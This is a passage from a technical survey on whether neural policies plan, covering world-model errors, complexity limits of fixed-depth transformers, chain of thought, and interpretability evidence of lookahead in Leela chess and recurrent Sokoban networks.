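If each step predicted by a learned model enlarges an existing error by 20%, ten steps multiply it by about six. When Hamrick and colleagues tested planning on unfamiliar Minipacman mazes, it began to hurt performance beyond 125 simulations with the learned model, but only beyond about 3,000 with the exact simulator. A more accurate model therefore allows more search before performance declines, but the eventual decline even with the exact simulator shows that errors in the values and the policy still set a limit.

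A policy does best in states like those it trained on. Liu and colleagues tested a rule that makes no predictions and replays the next five actions from the most similar recorded situation. It succeeded 83.0% of the time, compared with 83.8% when the world model chose among eight recorded options. When five extra actions had first displaced the starting state, the rates were 65.6% and 72.3%. That whole difference came from PushT, where replay succeeded 18.0% of the time and the world model's choices 47.7%. In the other three tasks replay did at least as well, so unfamiliar states favour planning only in some problems. Planning also cannot fully replace missing experience. In Minipacman it helped most when the agent had trained on few mazes, but that agent still scored far below one trained on the test mazes.

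A planner can use a new reward immediately, which should be its clearest advantage. Byravan and colleagues found that planning helped most in the task with thousands of target poses. But when they moved a trained model to a new task, learning was hardly any faster, because the planner still had no policy to propose suitable actions. The ability to handle a new goal without further training is a separate test, and it bears on what should count as planning.

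**Time available for each action.** *Model-Based Offline Planning* (2020) reports that a policy alone chose 362 actions per second, compared with 106 for a planner looking four steps ahead and 40 for one looking 40 steps ahead. The racing drone needs 100 commands per second, which leaves little time for search unless engineers can compute the planner's answers in advance. Tao and Wang's charging vehicle makes a decision about every 403 seconds, so it has time for a 42-second search. For PushT, Zeer and colleagues' program first simulates the policy's choice and searches for alternatives only if that choice would undo more than a set amount of progress. This cut the running time to about a third without lowering the success rate.

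## What a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute

The measurements so far come from particular networks, and a larger or better-trained one might do better. Complexity theory can set limits that hold for every network of a given design, however it is trained. These limits are based on how the computation a problem requires grows with the problem's size, for example as Sokoban grids get larger.

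### The limit on a single pass

A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. With five inputs and a threshold of three, it takes a majority vote. *TC0* is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve under two limits. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the size of the input, and the depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, cannot grow. In *uniform* TC0, one simple program must also be able to write out the circuit for every input size.

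In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in uniform TC0. They assume that each number inside the network has at most on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough to store the position of any input token, but not to store a long input in one number. The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a constant-depth threshold circuit, and joining a fixed number of these circuits gives another constant-depth circuit.

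Merrill and Sabharwal link this limit to the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train. Each layer processes all tokens at once, so the work can be split across many chips, but the model performs few steps in sequence. They suggest that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

### Which planning problems are out of reach

Of the larger classes, P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE allows unlimited time but only polynomial memory, and EXPTIME allows exponential time. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve a complete problem at every size, every problem in the class would also belong to a much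 smaller class. Where researchers have proved that the two classes differ, no fixed-depth transformer can solve a complete problem at every size.

| Problem | Complete for | Out of reach of a fixed-depth transformer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markov decision problem with every state listed | P | Only if uniform TC0 differs from P |
| Satisfiability of logical formulas (SAT) | NP | Only if uniform TC0 differs from NP |
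| Planning from a list of facts and action rules | PSPACE | Yes, proved |
| Sokoban on grids of any size | PSPACE | Yes, proved |
| Chess on an n×n board | EXPTIME | Yes, proved |

The first row comes from Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987). *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* also shows that a parallel computer can solve the problem very quickly if each action has only one possible outcome, so the difficulty in that row comes from chance. The chess result is from Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) and assumes that no rule limits the length of a game.

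The results in the PSPACE rows don't depend on an unproved assumption. A computer can evaluate a uniform TC0 circuit using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input size, and the space hierarchy theorem shows that polynomial memory solves problems that logarithmic memory cannot. A similar theorem about time separates EXPTIME from P, which contains uniform TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore list AI planning as unconditionally impossible for these transformers, but their result for SAT depends on an unproved separation between complexity classes.

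These classes sort yes-or-no questions, such as whether a Sokoban level has a solution, whereas a policy outputs an action. But a small change to a planning problem can make choosing the best first action as hard as answering such a question. Suppose the agent can either take half a point and stop, or attempt a puzzle that gives one point if solved. The best first action is to attempt the puzzle if it has a solution and to take the half point otherwise, so choosing correctly requires determining whether a solution exists.

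The theorem also covers some programs that search. AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move are a fixed number of passes through a fixed network, with simple bookkeeping in between, so together they amount to one much deeper circuit whose depth still does not grow with the board. In practice the simulations add a great deal, but the theory groups a fixed-budget search with a policy and separates both from a search whose budget grows with the problem. On n×n chess, even a search that takes polynomial time must fail in some positions.

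### What the proofs of autumn 2026 changed

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which every condition involves three variables, and held that any algorithm for n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives a faster algorithm that also counts the solutions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's algorithm runs in time

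2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

multiplied by a polynomial. This grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any c but much faster than a polynomial, so it does not put SAT in P, let alone in TC0. None of the rows in the table depended on the hypothesis. Results that did assume it have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that they may still be true. The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for example, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

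In November, the two companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), any circuit that computes the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries, using only addition and multiplication must grow faster than every polynomial. This proof does not apply directly to transformers, because they can also compare numbers. But earlier results already implied that transformers cannot compute the permanent. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) places them in a stricter form of uniform TC0, and Eric Allender had proved in 1999 that this form does not contain the permanent.

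P versus NP was still open on 4 November 2026, when Fortnow posted *Another Step Towards Optiland*. On 24 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he was 96% confident that P and NP differ. He had lowered his figure from 97% to 95% after the October refutation and raised it again after the November proof. Even a proof that they differ would not settle the first row of the table, because it would not separate TC0 from P. Separations from TC0 are hard to prove even for much simpler problems. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (March 2026) leaves open whether its own problem, about skills arranged in a tree of prerequisites, lies outside TC0.

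### How far the limits apply to real networks

Ordinary chess has a fixed board size, so theorems about growing boards cannot prove that a 16-layer network must make mistakes on it. In principle, a table could list the best move for each of the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, and looking up a move would take very few layers. The table would not fit in the largest ChessBench network, whose 270 million weights hold under 9 billion bits at 32 bits each, but nobody knows how far perfect play can be compressed.

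Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their results apply only to large enough inputs. The October refutation is an extreme example of how large that can be. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters of OpenAI's algorithm that it tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the refutation could be correct and still make no difference to any problem that anyone will solve.

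The impossibility proofs also assume that one network handles every board size. Training a separate network for each size, with unrelated weights, breaks this uniformity condition. A non-uniform family can even solve some problems that no algorithm can solve, since each network may have the answers for its size built in. Complexity theorists have long been unable to rule out that non-uniform TC0 circuits solve EXPTIME-complete problems. Even if such networks exist, there may be no practical way to find their weights.

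Worst-case results are also compatible with good average play. They imply that a given network fails on some Sokoban levels once the grids are large enough, but not that such levels are common. Similarly, chess policies miss many of the longer mates yet still play very well.

The most important practical objection is that an agent rarely needs the exact optimum. Consider a Markov decision problem with a discount of 0.9 whose states are all listed in the input. Each sweep of value iteration only multiplies, adds and compares, which takes a fixed number of layers. After 72 sweeps starting from zero, the error bound guarantees that acting on the resulting values loses less than 1% of the largest value of any state, ignoring rounding. The number of sweeps doesn't depend on the number of states. A fixed-depth network can therefore solve a P-complete problem approximately, even if it can't solve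 it exactly. With a discount of 0.99, the same guarantee takes 985 sweeps, so long horizons still require many layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal note that for many problems, even finding a nearly optimal answer is provably hard. Chess programs can't use this construction because they can't list every state in the input.

### Problems that have compact policies

Some planning problems are easy for a shallow network and others are not. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) try to explain the difference by examining how a planner works backwards from a goal. They study networks that represent objects and the relations between them, a family that includes transformers and can take in any number of objects.

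In Blocks World, a robot hand moves stacked blocks one at a time. Suppose the goal is to clear block B, which has A on top of it. The hand can lift A only when A is clear and the hand is empty. If another block is on A, clearing A becomes a new goal, and so on up the stack. At each stage the planner has to preserve only one earlier result, such as keeping A clear while it empties the hand. Mao and colleagues call the number of results to preserve the *width* of the problem. If a problem has width k and N possible facts, their backward search takes time on the order of Nᵏ⁺¹, provided that the planner can achieve the conditions in a fixed order and still follow the best plan.

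They then convert this search into a network. If the width stays constant, the network's layers need to track relations among only a fixed number of objects at once. The depth may still grow with the length of the plan, but it can be much smaller if a simple rule determines which subgoal to pursue, because the network then does not have to compare alternatives.

Mao and colleagues analyse six standard problems, five of which have constant width. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the depth is constant too. The depth grows with the height of the stack in Blocks World and with the length of the delivery route in Logistics. These depths come from circuits that the researchers know how to build, and they note that some problems have shortcuts. The sixth problem, Sokoban, does not have constant width. Moving one box uses up space that another box may need, so the planner has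 to track more conditions as levels grow. The researchers conclude that a small policy may not exist for such problems.

They tested these predictions by training networks on problems with up to 10 objects and evaluating them on problems with up to 50. The last two rows give the average plan length in steps, so lower is better.

| Task | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
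| Pick three matching parts, success rate | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| The same | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deliver by truck, success rate | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| The same | n/5 + 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear a block, steps taken | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| The same | n/10 + 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Picking the first of three matching parts requires looking two matches ahead, and two layers are enough for any number of parts. Truck routes get longer as the map grows, so a network with a fixed depth fails on large maps, while one that repeats its layers more often on larger maps succeeds. In the block-clearing task, both networks always reach the goal because moving clear blocks onto the table at random eventually works. With 50 blocks, however, the fixed-depth network's plans are over four times as long as the other network's. Whether that counts as failing to match a planner depends on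 whether the task rewards short plans.

### When the model is simpler than the best policy

A problem with simple rules can have a complicated best policy. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020) proved in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen even when the state is a single number.

In a simplified case, the state s lies between 0 and 1, and each step changes it to 2s if it is below ½ and to 2 − 2s otherwise. At the start, the agent bets on whether the state will be at least ½ ten steps later. The model is just two straight lines, and an agent that searches can bet correctly by running it ten times. But the correct bet switches 1,024 times as s goes from 0 to 1, because each step doubles the number of switches. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units would need over 1,000 of them to represent the correct policy exactly.

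A deeper network can do much better, because 2·relu(s) − 4·relu(s − ½) computes one step exactly. Ten layers with two units each can therefore compute the final state, in effect running the model inside a single pass. If the bet were about the state twenty steps later, this construction would need ten more layers, while the searcher would only need to run the same model for longer.

In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning via the Lens of Representation Complexity*, Feng and Zhong (2023) found similar gaps in problems built from logic. In one, the agent sees a formula and is rewarded for assigning its variables so that the formula is true. A shallow circuit can represent the transitions and rewards, but representing the best policy is NP-complete. Feng and Zhong also constructed problems in which the model and the best policy are both simple but computing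 the optimal value is P-complete, so a policy can be easier to represent than the value it maximises. Whether constant-depth networks of polynomial size fail in these cases again depends on unproved separations from TC0.

### Marking the decisions that need search

A system can use search for some decisions and not for others. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that mark which decisions need search. These policies are lists of rules, not neural networks, and they can store objects in named registers so that a later rule can refer to, say, the box chosen earlier.

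An ordinary rule must be safe for every object it could select. A *choose* rule needs only one of its candidates to work, because the program tries them in turn and backtracks after a failure. In Sokoban, for example, two boxes may both be movable even though pushing one of them leaves it stuck for good. An ordinary rule that allowed either push would be wrong, but a choose rule over the same boxes would be correct.

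A checker accepts a policy only after proving that the policy must stop. In Peg Solitaire, for example, it must stop because every jump removes a peg. Drexler and colleagues prove that a policy that passes this check stops after a number of steps polynomial in the number of objects. If such a policy solves every solvable task in a class, every solvable task has a plan of polynomial length. A computer can check such a plan in polynomial time, so deciding whether a plan exists is in NP. If the number of real choices also stays constant, a computer can try every combination of them in polynomial time, so the problem is in P.

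A Towers of Hanoi puzzle with d disks needs 2ᵈ − 1 moves, which is more than any of these policies can make when d is large. A simple rule gives each move, so the obstacle is the length of the plan, not the difficulty of choosing each move. These policies also cannot solve every Sokoban level unless NP equals PSPACE, although a policy may still solve many of them.

The argument also gives a limit for neural policies that does not depend on TC0. Suppose that, for each task size, we could construct in polynomial time a network of polynomial size and any depth that solves every solvable task in a class with short plans. Following the network's actions from the start would then show in polynomial time whether a task has a plan. If deciding this is NP-hard for the class, such a construction is possible only if P equals NP.

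Drexler and colleagues had a language model write policies for 43 sets of benchmark problems, with automatic checks to find errors. The policies solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, usually within a second, and solved more than the standard planners LAMA and BFWS. Only 11 of the accepted policies use choose rules. On one Sokoban benchmark, successful runs during validation needed at most seven real choices with at most seven candidates each, which allows no more than 960,800 sequences of choices, while one Freecell run made 1,072 real choices. The other 32 policies, including those for Blocks World, Logistics and Gripper, act without any search, so most of these benchmarks need no search once someone has found the right rules, at least if any valid plan will do. For Blocks World, however, they cite a proof that no general policy of this kind can always find the shortest plan unless P equals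 NP.

### Learning to search a graph

Even when a network could represent a good policy, training may not find it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives an example, the *path-star* task, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central node. The model gets the connections in random order, the centre, and the node at the end of one arm, and must write out the path from the centre to that node. Only the first step requires a choice, since every later node has a single way onward. Yet transformers trained in the usual way picked the correct arm no more often than chance, or about one time in five with five arms.

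A lack of depth doesn't explain this failure, because a network can follow a long arm in a handful of layers. If each node's first lookup finds the node after it, a second can reach two steps ahead, a third four and a fourth eight.

The failure comes from the training. At each step, the model receives the correct path so far and learns to predict the next node. After the first step, it can just look up the one connection that leads onward. This shortcut works for nearly all the predictions, so the model gets little useful signal for the choice at the start. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had models write the path backwards from the goal, every step became a lookup and the models learned the task.

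Researchers later found ways to teach models the forward version. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), Frydenlund proved that transformers can represent a solution, and improved results by training on the same graph with different goals. A follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), showed several ways for ordinary language-model architectures to solve the task. The original result is therefore evidence about one training method, not about what a single pass can compute.

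Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find paths in more varied graphs. With a suitable mix of training examples, the networks learned to search, and each layer extended the set of nodes identified as reachable. Training succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not fix this.

### Language models with and without written reasoning

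Merrill and Sabharwal's limit no longer applies once a model can read its own output, because each token it writes leads to another pass. Their paper *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a slightly generalised transformer can solve all the problems in P, and no others, if it first writes a polynomial number of tokens. It could then solve any listed Markov decision problem exactly. It still could not solve chess on an n×n board, and it could solve general Sokoban only if P equals PSPACE.

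Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, tested language models on fairly easy competition mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately, without writing anything first. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on problems that would take a strong student about 3.5 minutes, and this time had been doubling roughly every nine months. A language model estimated the times, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure. Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem in the prompt improved the answers of recent models. Repetition gives a network more tokens to process in parallel but no additional layers, so these models were not using all the computation that a single pass allows. These were not planning tasks, though, and the 3.5-minute figure can't be converted into a number of moves ahead.

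Written reasoning helps with planning only if the model uses it to compare consequences. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on questions answered by moving through a graph of facts. One version took whichever step looked best at the time, and another simulated where each step would lead. As the required paths got longer, the version that didn't look ahead lost accuracy faster. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the two versions performed equally well, so most of the lost accuracy came from poor choices at the start.

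They also prove that choosing by a local score can be arbitrarily bad. If the score ranks action a above action b, they can construct a problem in which a leads to no reward and b to any reward they like. This holds for a fixed ranking from any source, including a trained policy, because they construct the problem after the ranking is fixed. The proof doesn't show that the ranking must be short-sighted, since choosing by scores equal to the optimal action values would still give the best action without lookahead.

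## Whether lookahead can happen inside one pass

A short lookahead can fit inside a fixed number of layers, as the doubling problem of Dong, Luo and Ma showed. But training may not produce such a network, and playing strength alone can't show whether it has. Researchers have therefore examined the *activations* of trained networks, the numbers computed between input and output.

### Three hypotheses and how to test them

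Suppose a chess network chooses a knight sacrifice that leads to mate on the player's next move. It may be matching patterns, so that features of the current position, such as an exposed king, raise its preference for moves that usually work in such positions. It may instead represent one future line (the sacrifice, the capture, the mating move), so that the mate at the end raises its preference for the sacrifice. The third possibility, and the only one that is search in the usual sense, is that it represents several lines, with something like a score for each, and chooses the first move of the best one.

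| Hypothesis | What researchers should find inside the network |
| --- | --- |
| Pattern matching | No representation of later moves that affects the choice |
| One future line | A later move that they can read from the activations, and whose removal makes the first move less likely |
| Comparing lines | Several such lines at once, where spoiling the end of one line shifts the choice to another |

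Researchers use three main methods to look for these signs. The first is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some fact from the activations, such as the move the player will make after the opponent's reply. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. The probe might also compute the answer itself, so researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

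*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, then rerun it on the original position with the activations at one place replaced by those from the altered copy. If the output changes a lot, it depended on information stored at that place. *Ablation* sets an activation or a connection to zero and measures the damage. Removing any part of a network may do some harm, so an ablation is informative only when compared with a similar one elsewhere in the network.

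Most of these studies measure damage as a fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)). A fall of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

### One future line in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the policy of Leela's T82 network, which finished 566 Elo points behind the same network with search. The network has 15 layers, with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores each move using the activations for the squares where the move starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store later moves in the activations for those moves' squares.

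They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line of at least three moves, counting both sides' moves. They discarded a puzzle as too easy if a much smaller network gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of the player's moves at least 50%, and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50% so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4.

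For the patching test, they altered each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose alterations that made the correct move bad in Leela's output but hardly affected the small network, since those should involve more than simple patterns. Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the 61 unrelated squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55. In later layers, the square where the first move lands became the most important.

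Attention heads, which carry information between squares, appear to cause this shift. One head, L12H12, often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. The head has 4,096 links between pairs of squares. Cutting only the link from the third move's square to the first's reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while cutting the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

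Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads that link squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. They blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of the square where that piece lands. In the example, this would hide the effects of a rook on h4. The log odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

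The last piece of evidence comes from a probe that was given the landing square of the first move and correctly predicted where the third move would land in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The three results together are strong evidence that the network represents a later move and that this representation affects the move it chooses.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was most likely and easiest to detect, so their result doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary positions. Their filter also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, where the single link in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined.

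A more basic difficulty is that the network may need information from h4 because it has learned to recognise a familiar mating combination that includes that square. The heads that follow piece movements make this explanation less likely, because they suggest that the network works out what the rook would do on h4. But it may be hard to tell a large store of flexible patterns from a representation of one future line.

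### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can represent somewhat longer lines. Cruz gives the range as up to seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves and the immediate one, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Probes become less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh they are only slightly more accurate than probes on a random network. Patching the seventh move's square also has a small effect.

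That range is too short to explain all of Leela's successes. In the tests by Miłosz and colleagues, a stronger Leela network found the first move in about three quarters of mate-in-five positions, where the mating move is the ninth, counting both sides' moves. If this network's range is similar, it must find many of those first moves without representing the line to its end, perhaps by recognising that a forcing sequence is promising.

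Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and found that different attention heads matter for different arrangements. L12H12 is most active when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, especially if mate follows. L12H17 matters more in longer lines that do not end in mate. L12H12 responds to the same arrangement whether it occurs at the start of the line or several moves later. A general mechanism for chaining moves would behave this way, but so would a detector for a particular shape of exchange. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

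To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz looked for positions where it had two likely first moves, each leading to a different, clear line of three moves (A and B). Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and patching the square of A's third move often did the same for B's first move. A later move in each line therefore seems to affect the choice between them.

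Part of this effect follows from softmax. If A and B both have a probability of 50% and something lowers B's preference by 1, A rises to 73% even if nothing in the network compares the lines. The experiment therefore supports the claim that each line affects the preference for its own first move, but the comparison may happen only when softmax turns the preferences into probabilities. That could still count as a simple search if each preference reflected how its line turns out. Cruz's result suggests that it does, but the samples for individual arrangements were small (36 to 111 puzzles in the reported plots).

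### Correct solutions that the last layers discard

Representing the winning line doesn't guarantee that the network plays it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied a *logit lens* to the same Leela network, converting the activations after each layer into move probabilities as if the remaining layers added nothing. The resulting policies were weak at first and improved sharply near the end, from a rating of 1082 after layer 10 to 1670 after the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network.

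Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. They used filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so that it could play the rest of the line. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles. The network usually chose a quiet move instead, even though its value output nearly always favoured the solution.

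One possible explanation is that look-ahead fails in these positions and the middle layers find the move by luck. Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three kinds of test and found that it still operates:

| Test | Result on forgotten puzzles |
| --- | --- |
| Patching | The third move's landing square again has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers |
| Ablation | Cutting the single link in L12H12 does more damage than cutting the other 4,095 together in 61.6% of puzzles |
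| Probe | Finds the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles |

The ablation results also suggest that look-ahead helps the network initially rank the correct move first. Sandmann and colleagues looked at forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the correct move first. Cutting the link removed that move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. The final layer seems to override the correct move in many forgotten puzzles, since 63.4% of them were still solved just before its last sublayer.

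To find out what overrides the solution, Sandmann and colleagues compared the moves each layer favours using terms from an old Stockfish evaluation, such as king safety and threats. The early and middle layers favour attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favour safe ones. The researchers then estimated a change in the activations that would make the final policy give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it at the second-to-last layer. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

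The recovery is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, especially since steering in random directions helped much less. It is weaker evidence that steering only lets the network play a solution it had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Steering towards aggression helps in puzzles partly because the winning move is often aggressive. Overall, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

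Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training target caused the forgetting, since Leela's policy learns to predict how a search divides its visits among moves. They ran the search used in training on each forgotten puzzle, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so a network that matched its target would have solved nearly all of them. The preference for safe moves probably works well in most games and carries over to rare positions where it doesn't. Removing the last layer would weaken the network overall, since the full network is about 600 Elo points stronger than the policy read from the layer before it.

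### Separate pathways for candidate moves

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained simpler components to approximate each layer with a small number of active *features*, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "this square holds one of my pawns". They then suppressed features one at a time to trace which ones affect a given move and each other, and they call the result the move's reasoning pathway.

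The researchers compared the 100 most influential features for each of the top two moves in a position. Of all the features in the two sets combined, an average of 7.05% appeared in both, equivalent to about 13 shared features. This overlap fell to 1.63% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Features also affected others in the same move's pathway more than those in the other move's pathway. The network therefore computes its preferences for different moves largely in parallel.

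In one position where these pathways went wrong, White could mate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Suppressing the feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the mating move to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute the mistake to too much weight on defence, which resembles the preference for safety in the forgotten puzzles. This is a single case, and a one-move mate needs little look-ahead.

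Separate pathways do not amount to search, because a pattern matcher that scores each move independently would have them too. Leela's design also encourages them, since it computes each preference from the squares where that move starts and ends. To show that Leela compares lines, researchers would have to change the outcome of one line without changing the network's other information about the position, and find that the preference for that line's first move changes accordingly. Cruz's patching experiment comes closest, but patching from an altered board can change more than the outcome of a line. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares lines. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Leela represents a future line in some tactical positions, but only suggests that it compares several.

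### Recurrent networks that play Sokoban

Researchers have found more complete evidence of internal planning in networks that play Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. These networks are recurrent, so they don't strictly act in a single pass. The best-studied design, DRC(3,3), runs three layers three times for each action, which gives nine layers of computation in sequence. It keeps its internal state for the next action, so by the tenth action, up to 90 layers of computation may have contributed to a plan.

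Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced this design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and trained it by reinforcement learning, with no model of the game and no search. It solved 99% of test levels, compared with 96% for a large feed-forward network, which has no memory. On the hardest set, a larger recurrent version solved 80% of levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% but took ten hours.

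Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, including whether a system does better when it has more time. They forced the trained network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Its input did not change during these steps, but its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined what happens during the extra steps in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some change when they turn out to be blocked, or when the network reassigns a box to a different target.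 If the network has to wait for five steps, the routes match its later actions more and more closely as it waits.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether these plans cause the network's behaviour. They built levels with a short and a long route and changed the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never use. They also marked the first step of the long route. Making these changes in the network's third layer led the agent to walk the long route in 98.8% of levels and push a box along it in 80.6%. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

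Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six waiting steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the network solved only with this extra time, it had otherwise placed its first box about four steps too early, often before it had a plan for the rest. The extra time helps because it lets the network finish its plan before making a push that could leave the level unsolvable.

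The network had also learned to gain time. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward, and its decoded plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. Forcing the network to wait six steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent usually then took the same path. The network therefore uses more computation in some levels than in others, which a single feed-forward pass cannot do.

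These results show that the network forms plans and acts on them, but not that it searches. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan, and the benefit of waiting did not depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

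Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out much of the mechanism. The network stores its routes in grids of activations, most of which represent a single direction each. A high number on a square in the "right" grid means the agent will push a box right from there. The network applies the same learned weights around every square to extend routes one square at a time, so the weights contain part of a model of how boxes move. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.

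When a box has two equally good routes, both are active at first, then suppress each other until only one remains. When the researchers removed the connections behind this competition, both routes stayed active. This competition is closer to comparing lines than anything found in Leela. The route activations resemble action values in that targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But unlike true action values, they do not fall with each extra step. Short routes tend to win because they connect the box to its target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The same mechanisms appeared in four other networks they trained separately.

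Feed-forward networks are a stricter test of planning in one pass because they can't carry an unfinished plan over to the next move. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a feed-forward network trained on Sokoban. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that such a network had a plan that affected its actions, although fewer of their other findings from the recurrent network held for it. Neither group has described its feed-forward network's mechanism in nearly as much detail as is available for the recurrent network.

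### Rhymes and other plans in language models

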